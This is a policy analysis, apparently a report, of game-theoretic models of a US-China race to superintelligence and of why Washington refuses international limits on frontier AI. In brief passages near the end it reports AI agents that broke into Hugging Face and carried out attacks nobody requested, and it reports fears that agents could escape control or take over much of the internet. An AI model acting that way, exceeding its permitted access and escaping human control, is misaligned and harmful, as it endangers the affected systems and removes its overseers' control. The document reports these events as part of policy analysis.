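This leader prefers a joint race to joint restraint, even if it could be certain that its rival would keep the agreement. Game theorists call this a deadlock. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, by contrast, each side would rather have joint restraint than a joint race. Better monitoring helps in a stag hunt because it removes the fear of cheating, but it would not bring this leader into an agreement.

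The follower, with a 20% chance of winning, values the race at 0.34, so it would accept an agreement worth 1. It might therefore support equal limits just because it is behind, and its support would be weak evidence that it is cautious or cooperative in general. China fits this prediction only loosely, since it supports the UN talks but has not proposed a ceiling there.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) use nearly the same calculation in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a paper mainly about a device built into AI chips that would let other countries check how the chips are used. The appendix covers whether states would enter an agreement and keep it. It also values the agreement at 1 and losing at 0. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state does better in the agreement as long as its chance of winning a race is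 below 74%.

They then suggest that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values. With their example values it would not, because refusing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement. It would join if the risk were about 17% instead of 10%, or if winning were worth 1.38 instead of 1.5. Their suggestion is reasonable, but it depends on small changes in numbers that nobody can measure.

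One of the paper's formulas also appears to contain a slip. Under that formula, an agreement is stable whatever the chance of winning if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. Based on the paper's own payoffs, the threshold should be 1 minus that fraction. When winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is 33%, not 67%, so the slip understates how easily agreements can be stable.

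### What the agreement does to the lead

Valuing the agreement at 1 and winning at 2 implicitly assumes that the agreement is as good for the leader as an even chance of winning with no risk of catastrophe. In effect, the leader gives up its whole advantage by joining. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their version assumes "a very equal agreement" and mention that the follower could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

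A limit might instead leave the leader ahead. Suppose both states slow down, the danger disappears, and the leader still has an 80% chance of eventually winning. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, compared with 1.36 for racing, so the leader joins. It would join if racing carried any risk at all, because joining offers the same prize at the same odds without the danger.

Most real limits would probably fall between these cases. If losing is worth nothing, the value of winning cancels out of the comparison, and the leader joins as long as its chance of winning inside the agreement is at least 85% of its chance outside. In the example, its chance could fall from 80% to 68%. It therefore matters a good deal whether a cap on compute would shorten the American lead by about three months, the rough estimate for halving compute, or end it. No one has a good way to convert months of lead into a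 chance of winning.

### Is racing against the winner's own interest?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the stronger claim that racing is in no state's interest, even the likely winner's. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
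|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first step adds dangers that advocates of racing tend to leave out. An AI might escape human control, but even one that does what its owners want carries risks. Its owners could misuse it, or a rival could start a war to prevent them from getting it. Racing also gives safety researchers less time. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

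The second step is to question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one may be hard to keep, since rivals could steal the model or sabotage the data centres. After this change, racing alone is no better than joint restraint. The third step is to add what states could gain by working together on safety, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

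The argument about the prize is persuasive and matters a good deal to the participation condition. In the earlier example, the leader refused because winning was worth 2. If winning were worth less than about 1.47, the same leader would join, even with the same odds and the same risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore need to show only that a lead is worth somewhat less than its holder hopes.

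But the tables do not establish the claim about the likely winner, because each one gives both states the same payoffs. A state with an 80% chance of winning might prefer a joint race to joint restraint, and none of the four rows covers that case. The last step of the argument also assumes that useful cooperation is available, which is partly what is in dispute. The United States could agree that a working safety regime would be better than a race and still doubt that the negotiations would produce such a regime.

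Even in the last row, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The two philosophers take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. In a later article with a third author, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), they contend that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The public record could miss a secret programme, but if they are right, the United States may be helping to start a race by preparing for one.

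### A leader that pauses while the follower races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model of an AI race in 2016, in which competing teams decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Hostility between the teams affects the outcome, and knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely. Abraham and colleagues point out that the model leaves out why the teams invest in the race. It also does not allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning.

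Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that last restriction and ask when two unequal states would stop developing superintelligence. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, combines things like compute and research progress into one measure of how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
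- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which is worth 1. If C is 3, the catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build.
- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

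The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. About half or more therefore gave a figure below 10%, so 15% is probably higher than a typical respondent would choose. A higher figure may be fair for a winner that had raced, a case the surveys did not specifically cover.

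If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This is 50% when the states are level and approaches 100% as the gap, Δ, grows. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state gets a boost, B = (1 − s) / σ, which raises its chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues then work out how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing becomes the better choice. Their appendix has four thresholds, two for each state, but the leader's and the follower's have the same form. If Q is a state's own chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, it pauses in reply to a pause when

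C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

In both formulas, the less likely a state is to lose, the less it must fear catastrophe before it pauses. The next table gives the thresholds for a winner-take-all contest with low uncertainty (W = 1 and σ = 0.1, one of the cases the researchers plot).

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader pauses if the follower does | Leader pauses even if the follower races | Follower pauses if the leader does | Follower pauses even if the leader races |
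|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 |
| 80% | C ≥ 0.04 | C ≥ 2.9 | C ≥ 3.1 | C ≥ 14.8 |
| 90% | Any cost | C ≥ 1.0 | C ≥ 3.7 | C ≥ 16.8 |

Three of the four possible outcomes can occur when the states are level, depending on the cost. Below 1.6, both states race, an outcome called Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt called Trust, where joint racing and joint pausing are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, an outcome called Safe Harmony.

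In the fourth outcome, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races, so being ahead does not always lead a state to resist limits. This happens, for example, when the leader starts with a 90% chance of winning and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning to about 67%, but it is still the favourite, and it causes no catastrophe if it wins. Its expected payoff is 0.57, compared with 0.47 if it raced too. The follower races because it has little to lose and the leader's pause gives it a better chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.18, compared with 0.10 if it paused too.

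On these settings, Subversion requires a leader with at least a 79% chance of winning. It does not depend much on the assumption that racing carries a 15% risk. If the risk is 5% instead, a leader with a 90% chance of winning still pauses alone when the cost is between about 0.2 and 6. But a lower risk in this model also means a smaller boost from racing, because the same number controls both. The model therefore leaves out states that could gain a lot of speed by taking only a small risk, which would be harder to restrain.

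This result differs from the participation example mainly because a joint pause in the model of Roussel and colleagues leaves each state's odds of winning unchanged. The contest continues more safely until someone wins. The leader gives up very little by agreeing to such a pause, but it would find a long freeze that let the follower catch up much less attractive. The result is therefore good evidence that a large lead can let a state be cautious without giving up much, but weaker evidence that a leader would sign a binding limit, since the leader in Subversion has signed nothing and can resume racing at any time.

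Roussel and colleagues also believe that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of the government actions they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before the American position hardened. The model depends on how costly a catastrophe seems to the people who decide, and public concern does not always affect their view.

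### Refusing now in order to pause later

Some people who take the risks seriously also want the United States to race. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is well ahead can use part of its lead for safety work at the most dangerous moment, while one that is only just ahead could lose its lead if it stopped. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

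This argument points to a weakness in the participation condition, which treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed. Aarne and Petrie admit the same problem in their own model, because a state that was almost certain to win could give up some of its advantage to make the race safer. Suppose the risk in the earlier example is 40%. A leader with an 80% chance of winning values the race at 0.96 and joins the agreement. But if it believes it could slow down later, cutting the risk to 15% while its chance of winning fell only to 75%, it values the race at 1.28 and refuses to join. A government can therefore become more worried about AI without becoming more willing to accept a limit, as long as it trusts itself to slow down in time.

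The leading state might not actually stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, and they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In the model, safety advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is safe, both firms face a risk of disaster that usually grows as the gap widens, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

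In one type of equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then stops, even though the follower keeps going and catches up. After that, both firms advance only as fast as safety does. So the pattern that Aschenbrenner hoped for can be rational. Whether it occurs depends on how the danger from racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, compares with two cut-offs:

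lower cut-off = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cut-off = (1 − g) × α

Safety progresses at speed g, relative to a top development speed of 1. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. Below the lower of two cut-offs, the firms race and cannot sustain a joint slowdown, or pacing. Between the cut-offs, both racing and pacing are stable, much as in a stag hunt. Above the upper cut-off, pacing is stable but unrestricted racing is not.

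If α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half the top speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at nine-tenths of the top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because going at the safe speed then costs a firm less growth. (These are rates in the model's own units of time, and they do not correspond to percentages of real-world risk.)

In the middle range, the leader's choice depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up, but the rival keeps racing. The firm earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make racing the better choice.

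The model also gives a reason to doubt plans to pause later. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader never stops, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth. Existing AI systems would also remain dangerous during the pause. A state that waits until the danger is obvious may miss the best time to slow down.

Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan on more political grounds. The plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that China would later accept American terms or Washington could impose them without unacceptable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead time for safety work. The Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI, and Rendall and colleagues think it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. Even a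 willing government would have little time if the current lead is seven to nine months, and a longer pause could use up the whole lead unless Chinese progress slowed too.

### The inputs nobody knows

All these results depend on a few quantities that no government can observe. The next table uses the participation condition to show how high the risk of catastrophe must be before a state joins. The agreement is valued at 1, and losing and catastrophe are both valued at 0.

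| Value of winning | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance of winning | 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Joins at any risk | 17% | 26% |
| 2 | Joins at any risk | 37.5% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 63% |

The value of winning has the largest effect. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it close to 1. At the upper end of that range, a leader would refuse to join at almost any level of risk. A leader's choice therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, which analysts dispute. According to Rendall and colleagues, some expect it to neutralise nuclear deterrents, while others think countermeasures or espionage would soon cancel any advantage.

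The value of losing also matters, and the zero in these examples is probably too low, because a country that came second might still trade with the winner and use its technology. If losing is worth 0.5 and winning is worth 2, a state with an even chance and a 15% risk values the race at 1.06 and refuses an agreement that it would have accepted if losing were worth zero. Somewhat surprisingly, a state that is less afraid of defeat can therefore be more willing to race.

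The chance of winning is hard to estimate because nobody knows what level of AI capability would secure a lasting advantage, or whether any level would. The United States may be well ahead in models and chips without having anything near an 80% chance of a lasting advantage, and its leaders could refuse a limit because they overestimate that chance. A lead of a few months would matter a great deal if AI soon began to improve itself rapidly, but much less if progress remained steady and rivals could copy it.

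Aarne and Petrie put the risk of catastrophe at at least 10%, and Roussel and colleagues put it at 15%, both drawing on the same 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers. The difference changes whether a state joins only in close cases, such as when it has a 56% chance of winning a prize worth 2. A leader with an 80% chance would join only if the risk reached 37.5%, well above both estimates.

Officials may also put the risk much lower than the researchers do. If a government puts it at zero and winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the government gains by refusing whenever its chance of winning is above 50%. Even a slim lead would then be enough for it to refuse, and a better estimate of the lead's size would not change the decision.

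## Is it investment or politics that makes governments refuse?

A government answers to companies, legislators and voters who want different things, and its officials have their own convictions, though game theorists usually treat a state as one player with one set of payoffs. Investment in AI could lead a government to refuse limits because companies, shareholders and workers have money at stake, or because officials want to keep the lead that investment has given their country over a rival. These motives often go together, but a limit that preserved the American lead could still cost investors a great deal.

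### How much growth depends on AI

Some economists calculated that AI spending accounted for 92% of American growth in 2025, and others put it at 39%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. President Trump and his advisers took such figures as evidence of an economic renaissance that regulation must not hold back. Economists at several large banks have since estimated the direct contribution at as little as zero.

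Estimates of how much AI investment adds to US growth differ mostly in how they treat imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself, and about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips and other equipment, much of it from Asia. If a company spent $100 million on a data centre and imported all the equipment, only about $25 million would count as American output. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the contribution of AI investment in 2025 at 0.4%. If that means percentage points, AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the year's growth of roughly 2%.

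The latest figures have the same problem. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and fixed investment (spending on buildings, equipment and software) contributed 2.1 points of that. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), an article on a partisan commentary site, attributes 65% of American growth to AI. But analysts at the Russian firm Eyler calculated for the newspaper Kommersant (2026) that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in the same quarter. Statisticians subtract these imports because they are already counted under investment, not because buying chips shrinks the economy. AI's net contribution was therefore probably well below 65%.

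AI also supports the economy through share prices. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the first estimate for the quarter, while total wages had risen only 0.6% over the year after inflation. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* suggests that richer households were spending their stock-market gains. A limit that led investors to expect better models later could lower share prices and reduce spending well outside the technology industry. Share prices can also fall without a treaty. HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* mentions an AI-led sell-off that has since begun.

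Trump has linked his performance as president to these markets. Early in the General Assembly speech in which he rejected global control of AI, he boasted of 80 stock-market records in 12 months and $21 trillion in promised investment, according to Roll Call's transcript.

The boom hurts other parts of the economy. The National Memo blames it for more expensive computers and a shortage of construction workers in parts of the country. A limit on frontier training would also leave much AI spending unaffected, because most AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier developers. A limit would therefore likely cost the economy much less than the highest growth figures imply, but a president who believes those figures will still act on them.

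### A few companies and a scattered public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. Suppose a limit on frontier AI would cost five companies $20 billion each and be worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $340 billion and the companies would lose $100 billion. Each company would still have good reason to spend millions fighting the limit, while each citizen would have little reason to campaign for it, because they would receive the $1,000 whether or not they did. People abroad would also benefit, but they cannot vote in American elections.

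Companies spend heavily on politics by ordinary standards. According to federal disclosures, Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

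These sums predate most of the 2026 election campaign, so the final totals will be higher. Even so, $125 million is less than 0.02% of the $725 billion that the big technology firms planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The disclosures do not separate lobbying on treaties from lobbying on domestic law, which probably took up most of the lobbyists' time.

A 2025 Senate vote makes it hard to argue that AI companies simply get what they want from Congress. Republican lawmakers had tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill, with the support of the White House and much of the industry. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Common Dreams. The vote doesn't show that senators would support a treaty, though, since a senator can defend state laws and still oppose one.

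Most Americans say they would accept slower AI progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question did not mention China or a treaty, and some respondents might have answered differently if it had.

Opposition to the AI companies also crosses party lines. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both featured in plans for a "pro-human" event, according to The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026). But Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the growing public unease is about harms, such as unemployment, that have not happened yet and may never happen. Politicians who ignore this unease may not lose many votes.

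### Approval at home

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game in which negotiators bargain both with foreign governments and with their own legislators, parties and interest groups. Putnam called the range of deals that could win approval at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can conclude a treaty only if their win-sets overlap, so negotiators may have to reject terms they personally like.

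The Senate's two-thirds rule narrows the range of treaties the United States can ratify. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty, and those 34 could come from 17 states. A treaty limiting frontier AI would almost certainly need support from both parties. A president can avoid the Senate by joining an international agreement on his own authority, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement in 2016. Donald Trump later withdrew from it, also without Senate approval.

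The need for Senate approval could discourage a president from negotiating a limit. But it does not explain why the Trump administration refuses texts that senators never vote on, such as the Paris AI statement. Its officials say they object to the agreement itself, and have not said that they want a limit but fear the Senate would reject it.

### State investment in China

Chinese leaders do not have to win contested elections or persuade an independent legislature, and the public sees little of how companies influence them. But their government has a more direct stake in AI because it is one of the main investors. In 2017 it set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) puts state-led funding in the hundreds of billions and reports that the government now also wants AI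 to reach 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030.

The government that would negotiate a limit also set these targets, and local governments have put public money into the companies. But much of the plan is about using AI, and a factory can adopt a model that already exists. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes Chinese companies as pursuing wide adoption of cheap, open models, while American companies concentrate more on the frontier. A limit on the most powerful new models might hinder China's industrial plans less than it would hinder the business plans of OpenAI or Anthropic.

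The Chinese government regulates AI at home despite investing in it. It has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, according to The Indian Express. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could threaten the country's political and ideological security. Chinese leaders evidently accept some burden on the industry for the sake of political control. Their rules mostly concern what AI produces and how companies use it, so they are weak evidence of what limits Beijing would accept on how powerful models can be.

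### The reasons American officials give

American officials, including Kratsios at the Security Council, talk more about sovereignty than about share prices. Voters can remove the legislators who regulate AI at home, but they can't remove an international regulator.

The Blaze also argues that a global regime might restrict what an AI system may say, because the US Constitution does not bind foreign governments. This is a reasonable worry about broad regulation, but it has little bearing on a cap on training compute, which would contain no rules about speech.

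The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more specific. In passages quoted by Nextgov, officials complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas", and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The second complaint has some basis, as the Financial Times reported in 2019 that several Chinese companies were writing facial-recognition standards at the ITU.

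Officials also argue that the United States can manage the risks with the powers it already has. Kratsios told the Security Council that the government had tested new models with developers and set up clearinghouses to coordinate repairs to software flaws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Before his summit with Xi Jinping in September, Trump made the same point about the Justice Department, saying "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" But prosecuting a company after its model has done harm would be of limited use against the catastrophes that a limit is meant to prevent.

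The administration is divided on the risks themselves. Trump has called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax", according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. David Sacks, a venture investor who was Trump's AI czar and now chairs his council of science advisers, said in 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that the AI companies had exaggerated them far beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes these remarks approvingly.

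Sceptics can point to some false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared a flood of fake news and spam. The Blaze argues that such failed warnings should make people demand evidence for new ones. That is fair, and there is now some evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, and they are much better evidence about current systems than GPT-2, which could only write text.

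Some officials believe that a lead is the best protection. At a White House event in September, Trump said that the race would probably have no second place. Aschenbrenner's argument for staying ahead also has newer supporters, who worry much more about AI than Trump does. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the Institute for Progress, recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. Unlike Trump, they want the government to prepare now for the possibility of slowing down, including by developing ways to check compliance. Sacks maintains that China's compliance cannot be checked.

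### Do the stated reasons fit the record?

The Trump administration's distrust of international bodies extends beyond AI. It has also left the World Health Organization and cut funding for other bodies, most of which have nothing to do with AI companies. If distrust were the whole explanation, though, American officials should be more willing to discuss limits outside the UN. They have been willing to make smaller agreements outside it, and at the September summit Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Trump wrote that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", so his objection to a limit does not seem to depend on who would administer it.

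Doubt about the risks better explains the refusal to accept a limit, since nobody gives up much to prevent a disaster they consider imaginary. But doubt does not fully explain the order Trump signed in June 2026, which asked developers to give the government early access to new models so that officials could look for dangers to cybersecurity and national security. Officials seem to take misuse seriously but discount the possibility that an AI could escape human control.

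Investment could partly explain that doubt. People who expect to profit from AI, or to win elections on the growth it brings, have a motive to believe that the warnings are overblown, though this is hard to test from outside. The opposite suspicion is just as common. Sacks, for example, accuses AI companies of exaggerating the danger to obtain rules that would protect them from competitors.

Definitions are a smaller obstacle. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident, and governments that cannot agree on what counts as frontier AI will struggle to limit it. But Trump and Xi agreed to report "super intelligence" incidents. Five days later, Trump signed an order that gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of the term, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Governments that want an agreement can evidently agree first and define the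 terms later. A cap would need a more exact definition than a warning channel, because a company just over the limit would contest it. Negotiators could at least write the cap into a treaty as a specific amount of training compute.

### A change of president

The United States has had the best models under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but Biden's officials were much more willing to sign international texts. They also sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. Later that year Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI.

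In October 2023, Biden ordered developers to tell the government about very large training runs. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three weeks later Vice President Vance warned in Paris against excessive regulation. American developers were ahead both before and after the inauguration, so their lead cannot explain the timing of the policy change.

Investment is harder to rule out because it grew. According to Stanford HAI, private AI investment in the United States rose from about $67 billion in 2023 to $109 billion in 2024 and $286 billion in 2025. Growth that large might well make a government more protective of the industry, but most of it came after Trump had changed the policy. A new president with different views about regulation and international bodies is therefore the more convincing explanation.

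The two administrations look more alike on limits. Biden's order required companies to report large training runs but did not limit their size, and his negotiators tried to exempt private companies from the Council of Europe convention. His administration also began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, partly to preserve the American lead. Nobody publicly offered Biden a limit on frontier AI, so he may have been more open to one than this record suggests, but he did not propose one during two years of international summits.

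### When the developers asked for a slowdown

If Washington refuses limits because AI companies want it to, its position should have softened in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress. His reasons were that progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

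He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices from the inside. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
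- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei did not ask for a halt, and he also wanted to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Because the chip restrictions were part of what he wanted, that response is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a limit without them.

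Companies disagreed about the plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing and promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported it too, but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already had good reasons to make their systems safe, and said Meta had delayed an AI agent without asking rivals to do the same.

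At the Security Council on 23 September, Amodei and Altman asked for less than a slowdown. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their speeches. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to check commitments, common tests for dangerous capabilities, and notice of serious incidents. Altman asked for common standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing newly discovered threats. In a CBS interview around the same time, Amodei called an international speed limit a longer-term aim that would be very difficult to achieve.

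In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further on domestic law, proposing American legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic has a good deal of money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei published the first essay, the company was preparing to go public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Its last two quarters had been profitable, and it was beating OpenAI. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help preserve that position and reduce the pressure to spend on the next model. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

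A shared slowdown is a strange thing to request just before a share sale, because investors pay for expected growth and few companies advertise that their product might cause a catastrophe. Commercial interest explains the plan's limits on rivals and its chip restrictions on China better than it explains why Amodei called for slower progress at all. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes Anthropic's safety standards and says the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that is against its own interests.

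In a post on 13 September, Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their companies were the frontier, so they didn't need anyone's permission, and that demanding regulation first would look like an attempt to shut out competitors. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. Sacks also thought the two companies had commercial reasons to be careful, since a damaging cyberattack by their models could expose them to enormous lawsuits.

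His argument depends on how far ahead Anthropic and OpenAI are. If they are a duopoly, as he says, they could slow the frontier by themselves. But Townhall, in the same article, calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America, in which case other developers would soon overtake any two that held back. Google's best model was close behind theirs in October, so the second description seems more accurate. The two companies could still do more alone than they have done, though probably not enough to slow the whole field for long.

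### What the White House accepted

Six days after Kratsios rejected new global structures at the Security Council, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, teams to check that the controls work, outside auditors, and board oversight committees. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law. The accord sets no limit on how powerful a model may be or how quickly a company may build it.

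The outside auditors resemble Amodei's first step. So the White House agreed to something companies could do voluntarily but continued to refuse international rules, even though the heads of two leading developers had asked for them. This is fairly strong evidence that American officials do not simply repeat what AI companies tell them.

It is weaker evidence against investment as an influence, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not speak for everyone who has money in AI. Meta opposed a slowdown, and Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires. Trump thinks highly enough of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to have called him in the middle of a podcast interview. A president could also worry about growth and share prices without any company asking him to, and might worry more if the companies began to talk about slowing down.

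### The money or the lead

A government that protects AI investment mainly to stay ahead of China would keep advanced chips away from Chinese developers, while one that does so mainly for revenue would sell them. The Trump administration has done some of each. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 his administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Supporters of chip exports argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so revenue may not have been the only motive for the H200 decision.

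Trump and his advisers publicly justify refusing limits by citing the race against China much more often than growth. Public statements are imperfect evidence of motives, because "we must beat China" is easier to defend than "we must protect share prices". But the emphasis is consistent, and rivalry with China fits Biden's caution as well as Trump's refusal. Investment probably matters most because it creates a lead that presidents of both parties want to keep.

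Investment explains much less about the refusals of recent years. The Paris statement and the UN dialogue would have cost American developers almost nothing, so a government that cared only about their profits could have supported both. Trump's distrust of international bodies better explains these refusals, and his doubts about catastrophic risk make a limit even less attractive to him. A new president could bring the United States back to the talks within weeks, much as Trump took it out of them, and still be unwilling to sign a limit.

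## Why have Washington and Beijing agreed on warnings but not on limits?

A limit on frontier AI could either freeze the United States and China roughly where they are now or set a common ceiling that both could build up to. A freeze would keep China seven to nine months behind, with the United States holding about five times as much compute, so Chinese leaders have reason to dislike it. A common ceiling would let China catch up, which gives American leaders reason to dislike that option. The two governments could therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still find no limit that suits them both.

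In the earlier example, winning is worth 2 and a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A follower with a 20% chance of winning would accept an equal agreement worth 1, but a freeze that kept its chance at 20% would be worth only 0.4 to it. It would refuse the freeze if it thought its chance in a race was better than about 24%, and a government that aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 may well think so.

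### Why a bargain can fail when both sides would gain

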